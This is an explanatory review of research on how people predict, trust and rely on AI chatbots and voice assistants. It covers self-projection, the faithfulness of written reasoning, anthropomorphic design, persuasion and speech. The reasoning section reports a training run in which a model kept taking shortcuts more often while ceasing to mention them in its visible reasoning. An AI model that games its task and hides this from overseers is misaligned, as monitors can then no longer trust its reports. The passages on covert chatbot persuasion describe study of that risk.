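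Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot in the same situations. They saw its instructions, which were to act for a busy user who might earn tokens from its answer. Each prediction within 10% of the actual average earned a further ten cents. The chatbot was GPT‑4o, but participants weren't told this.

| Decision | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT‑4o's choice |
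|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
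| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

The figures are averages. In each of the nine decisions, including the two omitted here, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT‑4o chose. He and colleagues score the predictions from 0, where the prediction matches the human average, to 1, where it matches the AI. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. They slightly overstate how far the predictions moved toward the AI's choices, because they ignore direction. In the 35% gamble, people expected the AI to bet a little more than they did, but it bet far less.

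No simple correction would have fixed these predictions. GPT‑4o gave away more money than people expected, but it almost always betrayed the other player in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Assuming that AI is nicer than people therefore wouldn't have worked in both cases. Thinking of the AI as a loyal assistant doesn't help much either, because a loyal assistant might betray the other player to earn more for her employer, but she probably wouldn't give half of her employer's money to a stranger.

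People are much better at predicting each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other people. They expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the true average was 20. They expected 56% to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. Because the human model works well on people, it is tempting to apply it elsewhere.

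### Assuming that the AI shares your tastes

Participants also expected the AI to choose as they would. When one participant gave a stranger ten more tokens than another did, the first typically expected GPT‑4o to give about three and a half more than the second expected. This pattern, which He and colleagues call self-projection, appeared in every decision. The equivalent figure was lowest in the prisoner's dilemma, at about one and a half in ten, and ranged from about three and a half to five in the other decisions.

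To check whether participants were simply repeating their earlier answers, the researchers also asked them to predict the AI's choice in a problem they had not faced themselves, about sharing 200 tokens. Participants who had been generous in the earlier sharing problems expected the AI to be generous too, while their willingness to gamble was much less related to their predictions. So people seem to project general preferences, such as generosity, onto the AI, as well as particular numbers.

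On average, participants projected their own choices onto the AI about 87% as strongly as onto other people. They may not have thought of the AI as human, though. The researchers suggest that some people believe developers design AI to behave like humans, but also that people may use their own choice as a guess because they have no better information. Every participant read the same description of the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a chat window or a human name increases projection.

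Experience didn't seem to help. People who used generative AI at least two days a week predicted GPT‑4o's choices no better than lighter users, and people who paid for it did no better than those who didn't. Neither group projected much less. These comparisons are between different people at one time, so they don't rule out that an individual could learn. Ordinary use also gives little practice, since few people ask a chatbot how much of their money to give away and then find out what it would have chosen for someone else. Participants also got no feedback during the experiment.

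Participants who agreed that AI decisions are on average similar to human ones made errors about 8% smaller than those of other participants. If belief in a human-like AI were the main cause of the bad predictions, these participants should have done worse.

GPT‑4o is now an old model, and the researchers made it answer without first working through the problem. Newer systems may choose differently, and He and colleagues accept that future models may come closer to what people expect. They think self-projection is more likely to last. If a cautious user and a reckless one each expect the same AI to share their attitude to risk, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the AI does. Personalization would reduce the problem, but only for the tastes the AI has learned about.

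### How projection leads to bad delegation

He and colleagues use a simple model to work out what these mistakes could cost someone who delegates decisions to an AI. For any decision, there is a choice that would suit the average person who understood the situation. This user's ideal choice differs from it by θ, her personal taste. The AI's choice differs from it by b, its bias. The user, however, believes that the AI will choose

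the average person's ideal + r × b + ρ × θ.

Here r is how much of the bias she foresees, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it), and ρ is how far she projects her own taste onto the AI, also from 0 to 1. Someone with accurate beliefs has r = 1 and ρ = 0. The loss from a choice is the square of its distance from her ideal. If the AI's bias averages out to zero across decisions, she expects delegating to cost her

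r² × (the average of b²) + (1 − ρ)² × θ²,

while the true cost is the average of b² plus θ².

A woman, for example, might be deciding how much to give to a charity she knows little about. She would always give $10 more than the average person. The AI can tell how good the charity is, but half the time it gives $10 more than the average person would like, and half the time $10 less. In units of $10, θ and the average of b² are both 1. She foresees half of the AI's bias and projects half of her generosity onto the AI, so r and ρ are both 0.5.

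| | When the AI errs upwards | When it errs downwards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects it to miss her ideal by | $0 | $10 | 0.5 |
| It actually misses her ideal by | $0 | $20 | 2 |

If she neither delegates nor investigates, she will give what she would give to a typical charity. Suppose she loses 1 on average by doing this, because charities vary, and that investigating would take more time than it is worth. Her best option is then to give her usual amount. But she expects to lose only 0.5 by delegating, so she lets the AI decide and loses 2. She would have been better off if the AI hadn't been available.

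She could reduce the loss by telling the AI that she is more generous than most people. That would deal with the part due to her taste, but the AI's own bias would remain.

A better AI can make things worse for such a user. Suppose everyone has the same taste, and the AI always gives $21 too much. The user foresees only half of this error, $10.50, so she expects to lose about 1.1 by delegating. Choosing uninformed loses 1, so she makes the decision herself. The developer improves the AI so that it gives only $19 too much. She now expects an error of $9.50 and a loss of about 0.9, so she delegates, and actually loses 3.6. The AI has improved on every decision, but not by enough to justify delegating to it. A user with accurate beliefs would have refused both versions, so the upgrade would not have hurt her. The harm ends once the AI's error falls below $10, because delegating is then worthwhile.

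Unusual tastes can protect people from this mistake. If the AI always chose what suited the average person, a user with ρ = 0.5 whose ideal was $19 above that choice would still delegate, and lose 3.6. A user whose ideal was $21 above it would notice enough of a mismatch to refuse to delegate, and lose only 1.

The theory is mainly about delegating too much, because when the AI's bias averages out to zero, projection always makes delegation look better than it is. GPT‑4o's bias in the sharing problems didn't average out, since it gave away more than people did in every one. By the experiment's estimates, a user who would give a stranger 50 tokens out of 100 would expect GPT‑4o to give about 40. It gave 49, so she might refuse to use an AI that would have done almost exactly what she wanted. A user who would give nothing would expect it to give about 22, and might be unpleasantly surprised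 by how much it gave.

Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so the losses are theoretical. People who hand real decisions to an agent may be more careful than the people in the model, or may set limits on what the agent can spend.

### Reasoning that reads like thinking aloud

Some products show users the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning seems familiar because it reads like someone thinking aloud. Readers naturally assume that the steps they see are the ones that led to the answer, and that nothing important is left out.

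A model's written working can be useful without being an accurate record of its reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly opinion has swung. A team at Apple called such reasoning an "illusion of thinking" and found that it collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Models that reason this way then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Those successes show that models trained to write out their working can do very difficult mathematics, but they do not show whether a reader can use the text to work out how a model reached its answer.

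A model's reasoning and its answer sometimes contradict each other. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself and apologizing. They suspect the model has a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, though its reasoning showed no sign of one.

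*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning depend on which. Participants saw a question and the model's steps, with one step marked as the target and four earlier ones as candidates. They had to choose which of the four, if removed, would change the target, and they got a hint about what the target would change to. The study found that people misread how the steps depended on each other. A passage can therefore be easy to follow and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how the model got from one step to the next.

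Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from Google's products, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

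Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. They could have predicted the actual result by comparing the model to an employee whose manager penalizes her for admitting to shortcuts in her notes. She may well stop admitting to them but keep taking them. It is a mistake to compare written reasoning to a person's private thoughts when it has come under the same sort of pressure as a report to a manager. Marks and colleagues consider it unclear whether models treat written reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour or as a separate calculation that helps produce it. If it is a separate calculation, both human comparisons may be unreliable.

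Written reasoning may also come to show less of the work a model does. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a Slashdot repost of a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If so, the visible steps could still read like a complete train of thought while more of the calculation happened outside them.

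## Do people trust a chatbot more when it writes like a person?

People can predict a chatbot's tone fairly well by picturing a person. But the tone may affect how much they trust what the chatbot tells them, and a developer can change it with a paragraph of instructions. Warm wording, a first name and a question about the user's day are human-like cues, design features that invite people to attribute human traits to something that isn't human. Psychologists call this attribution anthropomorphism.

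This concern is older than language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon later described experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary computers. In one, people rated a computer more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one. They knew it was a machine and denied being polite to it. According to *Why we believe chatbots*, users of current systems interpret politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence, and so examine the answers less critically. The early findings alone don't show this, because people can be polite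 to a machine, or confide in it, without believing what it tells them.

### Believing a false answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people more credulous by building a health assistant that gave false advice. They asked 477 American adults to help test what they described as a new product. Each participant chose and sent one of a set of sample questions. One of the false claims in the replies was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

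The assistant, called Aida, followed the same prepared script with everyone, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment. Only the more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to details from the start of the chat, and displayed its answers letter by letter as if typing.

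Participants found the false information more credible when Aida was more conversational. They may still have thought it unlikely, so the result doesn't show that they would have replaced chemotherapy with ginger. Liao and Sundar think the conversational style weakened a common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. It didn't make people think Aida was more accurate or objective, so it seems to have reduced distrust without giving them a new reason to believe Aida. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar, with the same design and number of participants, instead attributed the result to a feeling of being in someone's company. The effect is therefore better established than the psychology behind it.

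The experiment changed Aida's style but kept its false claims the same, as a test of distorted trust requires. But it measured belief only in false advice, so we can't use it to study under-reliance.

Other studies have included accurate information as well. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people could tell true claims from false ones overall, but the format substantially affected how credible they found the false claims, and conversational formats could make these more believable. This concern applied to discussion forums as well as language models, so part of the effect may come from conversation itself, whether the writer is a person or a model. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared conversational agents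 with a static online encyclopedia and also found that conversation raised credibility. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed with more of a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer, even though they had fact-checking tools.

These results support the claim that a conversational format can distort trust. The health-information study suggests that the format does more than make people uniformly more willing to believe what they read.

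### Who checks the answer?

Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check Aida's information. One group had no way to do so. A second saw a cue but couldn't act on it. (McVerry describes this cue as a small icon warning of possible errors, and Век as a "check this information" button that didn't work.) A third group had to click a button and check before continuing, and a fourth could check or skip.

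The cue alone made almost no difference to trust. People who actually checked found the information much less credible and trusted Aida less.

In the group that had a choice, 61 of 122 people clicked the button. They may already have been more doubtful than the others, so clicking may not explain all of their scepticism. Suppose half of a group would rate Aida's advice 5 out of 7 for credibility, and the other half would rate it 3. If only the doubters click, the clickers will average 3 and everyone else 5, even if the check doesn't change anyone's rating.

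The group that had to click avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to it at random, giving it the same mix of people as the group that couldn't check. If checking had no effect on trust, both groups would average 4, so any lower average would have to come from the check. Trust fell among people who clicked, including those who had no choice, so earlier doubts probably don't explain the whole effect.

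*The Decision to Verify* found that whether people checked depended on their own characteristics, with some always checking and others never doing so. An optional verification button may therefore mostly help people who would have checked anyway.

In ordinary life, people seem to check health advice from chatbots less often than Aida's users did. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the information, while 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. This is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because people also acted on chatbot advice less often, and someone who has decided to ignore an answer has no reason to check it.

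*When the source is a bot* found that people using Google often questioned the reliability of sources or compared several results, but tended to accept a chatbot's responses as given. Every participant asked the chatbot at least two questions, but they didn't use later questions to test its earlier answers. The layout may matter as much as the friendly wording, because a page of search results shows competing sources side by side, while a chat window usually gives one answer.

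Checking was also unusually likely to reveal an error in Liao and Sundar's experiment, because the information was false. With a system that is right 95% of the time, nearly every check would confirm the answer. That could build warranted trust, but people could also conclude that checking is a waste of time.

### Human-like design without extra trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which more human-like design did not increase trust overall. In the experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT‑4o in their own languages about harmless everyday subjects such as food. They all knew they were talking to an AI.

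The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and its social behaviour. The human-like version had a human emoji and a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave quick, consistent, neutral replies. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version kept to facts and the task. Combining these gave four chatbots, each with about 600 users.

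Participants rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The human-like presentation alone raised the average by 0.20 points, the sociable behaviour alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. These increases were reliable but modest, so the experiment measured the effect of making an already fluent chatbot somewhat more human-like.

People also wrote more to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). This means that a randomly chosen user of the most human-like version would have written more than a randomly chosen user of the least human-like one about 57% of the time. The most human-like chatbot also wrote more, so each side's writing may have prompted more from the other.

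The researchers measured trust by what people did in a game with real money. Each participant started with 100 points and could send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times what the participant sent, then decided how many points to return. A participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot received 120. She would finish with 120 points if it returned half, or 60 if it returned none.

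People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, human-like design again made no significant difference overall. Three of the four authors work at Google, which has a commercial interest in such results, but they have published the data and analysis code.

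The game is good evidence about one kind of trust, but it is a rather odd measure of whether people would believe a chatbot's answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, so anyone who sent points was betting on its generosity. Someone could expect no generosity from a chatbot and still believe what it told her about ginger.

The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's self-reported trust, their desire to use the chatbot again, and their sense that it would make a good friend. In Japan, human-like presentation without sociable behaviour reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with human-like machines may expect more of them and notice more quickly when one seems inauthentic.

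These country results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the least human-like one on six outcomes in each of six countries. Even if the design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would look statistically significant by chance. The Brazilian results are in the same direction on several measures, but these aren't independent, since someone who enjoys a conversation may give higher ratings on everything.

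### Seeming human and seeming capable

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues based their cues partly on an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries. After a short chat, 75% of them rated the chatbot on the "conscious" side of the scale. But when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how well the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% its speed. The exact percentages are uncertain because the human coders often disagreed about how to classify an answer. Still, many people seem to call a chatbot conscious when asked whether it is, though consciousness wasn't what they had noticed about the conversation.

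In the later experiment, the most human-like design raised seven of ten ratings but left perceived competence, intelligence and consciousness unchanged. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this may explain why trust didn't rise. People found the chatbot more human-like but didn't change their minds about whether it could help them.

Another experiment varied how competent the chatbot appeared as well as how friendly it was. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people in Los Angeles, with an average age of 21, for more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For half the participants, the researchers instructed the model to show three levels each of warmth and competence. For the other half, they varied affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy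 (understanding someone's state of mind), also at three levels each. Participants rated every combination on seven-point scales.

| Change in average rating from lowest to highest level | Human-likeness | Trust | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| More competence | No reliable change | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| More affective empathy | +0.49 | No reliable change | No reliable change |
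| More cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |

The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but no reliable effect on how human it seemed. A chatbot that expressed more shared feeling seemed more human, but people did not trust it more.

Warmth raised trust and made the chatbot seem slightly more competent, a mild version of the inference described in *Why we believe chatbots*. Cognitive empathy had a larger effect on perceived competence. That effect is easier to justify, because working out what someone means is part of giving useful advice. But a chatbot can show that it has understood a worried patient's question and still answer it wrongly.

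It would be good for people to trust a chatbot more if it really was more competent, but Kadambi and colleagues measured trust with ratings, which don't show whether people accepted more wrong answers. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle found the chatbot more human-like than those who discussed biology or American history did, but trusted it about as much.

Most of the gains came between the lowest and middle levels. Increasing warmth from the middle level to the highest made no reliable difference to trust. This may explain part of the disagreement with the six-country experiment. GPT‑4o is quite sociable by default, so even its plainer versions may already have been warm enough that more warmth made little difference. The participants in Los Angeles also saw nine combinations in a row, which made differences easy to notice, whereas people in the six-country experiment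 saw only one version.

Removing emojis and small talk from a capable chatbot may therefore have little effect on users' trust, while fixing a cold or dismissive tone may have a much larger one. Neither change would make the answers more accurate.

### Presenting a model as a companion

Companies can also make a model seem more human by the way they describe it, without changing its output. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and the third presented them as companions with agency and intentions.

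Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models possessed 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive and emotional capacities, but not for physical ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video.

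The companion video made language models seem most human, but people who watched it trusted the models' outputs least, averaging 4.31. Those who watched the tool video trusted them most, averaging 4.77, and the other two groups fell in between. This makes some sense, because people choose companions and reference books for different reasons.

A second experiment in August 2025 tested reliance directly. Chen and colleagues gave 604 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a response attributed to a model called Theta. Half of the responses were correct. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but that diving there is completely banned.

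| Video | Answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Across all groups, people agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. That would normally mean 80% over-reliance and 29% under-reliance. However, the questions were deliberately obscure, and Chen and colleagues suspect that participants' own mistaken beliefs often matched Theta's errors, so some participants may have chosen the same wrong answer without any help.

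The machine video had one effect, which was to make people less likely to agree with self-contradictory responses. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of them, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines helps people stay vigilant. The result does show that viewers were paying attention to a fault they could see, but half of the self-contradictory responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

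### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments asked people to make different judgements. Aida's users had to decide whether to believe a specific medical claim. Most didn't know enough to judge it themselves, and Aida's manner was one of the few other things they could use. People chatting about food had much less to be wrong about, and when asked afterwards whether they trusted the AI, they could draw on their existing opinions of AI. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues accept that human-like design may have different effects when people seek medical or financial advice. A person could truthfully report no extra trust in a friendly chatbot, yet accept a wrong answer from it that she would have questioned if a drier chatbot had given it.

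This can't be the whole explanation, because Theta's users also had to judge specific answers, and the companion video didn't make them agree more often. But only the introduction differed in that experiment, and everyone read answers in the same style. Warmth in the conversation itself may influence people more than what they heard about language models a few minutes earlier. The questions about food and diving also had much lower stakes than a question about cancer.

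Researchers also use "human-like" for quite different features. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, analysed responses from 373 people and separated impressions of a chatbot's appearance, capacities and personality. A human emoji makes a chatbot look more human. When Aida referred back to an earlier detail, it seemed to have listened, which is a capacity. A kind remark suggests a warm personality. A chatbot can have any one of these without the others, so an experiment that changes several at once can't show which affected trust.

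The way researchers measure reliance matters too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, more people overused the AI when it looked human. Participants were choosing who should do a job, which resembles a manager's decision to give work to a chatbot more closely than rating the AI's sincerity or deciding whether to share money with it does.

Culture may account for some of the remaining differences. Liao and Sundar, Kadambi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all recruited participants in the United States, so their results may not apply in Japan or Brazil. But culture can't explain why Americans in one experiment trusted a warmer chatbot more, while Americans in another trusted models presented as companions less than models presented as tools.

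The evidence gives designers of health chatbots more reason to worry about small talk than it gives designers of recipe chatbots. It does not support a general rule that people trust a chatbot more when it is more human-like. But when researchers tested belief in false information, a conversational style often made people more likely to believe it, and participants' overall opinions of AI would not have revealed this effect.

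### The persuader in the chat window

A polite chat window can also lead people to think of a chatbot as an obliging assistant and underestimate how persuasive it can be. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People know that a canvasser at the door wants something, but a chat window looks the same whether the system is explaining a policy or trying to change someone's mind about it.

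Persuasiveness is also a poor sign that a system is right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. The paper considers why false claims might even have an advantage, since a model that ignores the truth can use whatever argument is most compelling. A user persuaded by a chatbot has learned that it argues well, perhaps better than she expected, but she still has to check the facts.

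Hackenburg and colleagues' results show more clearly that the systems are persuasive than that the chat window hides how persuasive they are. To show the latter, researchers would need to ask people beforehand how much they expected a chatbot to change their views, then compare their answers with how much their views actually changed.

Covert persuasion seems much less powerful than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Perhaps the policy seldom came up, or perhaps people pay little attention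 to an argument made in the middle of something else. Either way, the friendly form gave the chatbot little power to change people's views by stealth.

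## Does a human voice change how much people trust AI?

A text chatbot can convey warmth only through its words. A voice adds tone, pace and pauses, which can make the same sentence sound cheerful, bored or worried. Listeners also have no text to look back at. Voice can therefore affect how human a system seems and how easily people can check what it tells them. It can sometimes also affect how good the system's answers are.

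### What speech adds and removes

Listeners use the sound of a voice to judge how sure the speaker is. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kirkland and colleagues in which filled pauses such as "um", speaking rate and pitch all affected how confident a speaker seemed. These cues are useful when the speaker is a person. For example, a pharmacist who slows down and says "um" before stating a dose may well be unsure of it.

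Hesitation in synthetic speech may have nothing to do with doubt. For an experiment, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues produced a human-like voice by adding breaths and the German "ähm" to a script they had already written. The voice would have hesitated in the same way if the diagnosis had been absurd. Smooth delivery is also poor evidence that a statement is true, because speech software reads false sentences as fluently as true ones.

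Speech also makes an answer harder to examine. Suppose a patient asks about an antibiotic and hears that the usual dose is 250 to 750 milligrams once a day for 5 to 60 days, depending on the infection. She has to remember four numbers while the voice keeps talking, whereas on a screen she could reread them, notice how wide the ranges are, and follow any link to the source. A transcript solves much of this problem unless the listener is driving.

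### The same answers, read or heard

The antibiotic answer comes from an experiment reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) by Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Everyone got the same answers. Half of the participants only read each answer in a speech bubble, while the other half also heard a computer-generated voice speak it.

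After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. Those who heard the voice rated the answers more accurate. They also found the system more human-like, though the published estimate implies a difference of only about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25. The voice made no overall difference to ratings of risk, intention to check, or how trustworthy people found the system as a whole. The study collected more than 43,000 ratings of individual answers, enough to detect even a small effect on accuracy ratings.

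Cohn and colleagues also varied whether the system introduced its answers with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording made no general difference, although people rated medication answers as more accurate and career answers as less accurate when the system said "I". Participants may have stopped noticing a phrase that opened every answer, whereas the voice continued throughout.

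Asking only about people's general trust in the system would have missed an effect on how they judged particular answers, as with the friendly health chatbot Aida. But this experiment didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the voice distorted trust. If most of the answers were right, higher ratings may even have been an improvement. People in the voice group also both heard and read each answer, which might have made it easier to understand and so more convincing. Because the text stayed on the screen, they could reread it, which people can't do in a purely spoken conversation.

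*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,530 adults from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, rated the system lower for trust and accuracy than older people did, but adding a voice raised perceived accuracy similarly across the generations. The study used the same design as the 2024 paper and may have included some of the same participants, so it isn't clearly an independent confirmation.

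### A human voice or a mechanical one

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared an expressive, human-like voice with a flat synthetic one, which they had made lower and slightly slower. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses, and rated their confidence. They then heard an AI recommendation, with no text on the screen, and chose again. Everyone heard both voices, and the wording for each diagnosis was identical.

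Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely changed when it contradicted them. None of these effects differed reliably between the voices, even though participants perceived the voices as markedly different.

This is useful evidence that sounding human doesn't greatly increase the influence of AI advice, but it can't rule out a modest effect. Each voice contradicted participants in only 162 trials, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. Sixteen people took part at a live event in return for pizza, and many participants came from the researchers' extended networks.

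The experiment also provides little evidence about whether participants' trust was well calibrated. The researchers wrote the cases from an artificial dataset, no doctor validated them, and the researchers didn't count any diagnosis as correct, so someone who switched may have been correcting a mistake or making one. If a patient and an AI agree on a wrong diagnosis, her added confidence could lead her to put off seeing a doctor. These results suggest that a mechanical voice would reassure her about as much as a human one.

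The results of the two experiments are compatible because Cohn and colleagues added a voice to text, while Röthlingshöfer and colleagues changed the kind of voice. Hearing any voice at all may matter more than how human it sounds. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a survey of earlier research in which people generally found human-like voices more likeable, and often more trustworthy, but the evidence that such voices changed behaviour was inconsistent.

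### When the spoken answer is worse

How much people should trust a spoken answer depends on how well the system performs when it speaks, and in 2025 the gap between voice and text systems was large. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,931 questions from existing written tests into speech, put them to 12 voice systems, and compared the results with those of leading text models.

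| Questions | GPT‑5 (text) | GPT‑realtime (voice) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 6.1% |
| Factual recall | 48.3% | 27.4% |

The best text models averaged 54.0% across all five kinds of question, while the best voice systems averaged 11.3%. Systems that began to reply within a second and a half scored around 10%.

Lin and colleagues explain this by comparing writing to drafting and speech to live performance. A text model can try one approach, find a mistake and start again before the user sees anything. A voice system that has to reply at once can't take back its opening words, and may then build on a bad start. The researchers found that such systems tended to give wrong answers that still sounded fluent. Replying quickly makes a voice system seem attentive, but it was also part of the reason its answers were worse.

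The figures overstate how much speech itself lowers performance, because they compare GPT‑5, which was built for accuracy, with GPT‑realtime, which was built for speed. The researchers also tested a system in which GPT‑5 did the reasoning and a faster model turned it into speech. It did better than the ordinary voice systems but still much worse than text. Newer products such as GPT‑Live divide the work similarly, and the gap has probably narrowed since.

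The way people phrase spoken questions can also make the answers worse. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models on written questions and on versions reworded in a casual spoken style. Accuracy fell reliably in 21 of 30 comparisons and rose reliably in one. On one programming test, the score of Qwen3‑8B, a small open model, dropped by 20.3 percentage points. Removing the "um"s and "er"s didn't help, because the rewording had changed the structure of the question, and the models sometimes solved the wrong problem. Users who expect a voice assistant to ask what they meant, as a friend might, may instead get a confident answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

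Challenging a spoken answer may not be a reliable way to check it either. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested whether audio models would change their answers in response to user cues. Misleading cues swayed the models more when a synthetic voice spoke the instructions, while their acceptance of valid corrections didn't reliably fall. A user who questions a right answer aloud might therefore cause the model to change it, and wrongly conclude that her suspicion was justified.

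### Enjoyment and security

Trusting a voice assistant also means trusting it to keep people's information safe. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, from the University of Kansas, describes a 2026 study by a team including Andrew Chen, a professor at the university's business school. The team surveyed 277 voice assistant users. Human-like qualities, such as a friendly voice, were associated with greater enjoyment, and people who enjoyed an assistant more saw less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk once enjoyment was taken into account.

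Chen explains this as a mental shortcut. Users can't inspect the technology behind a voice assistant, so they judge whether it is safe by how they feel about talking to it. Perceived risk also fell more steeply at higher levels of comfort.

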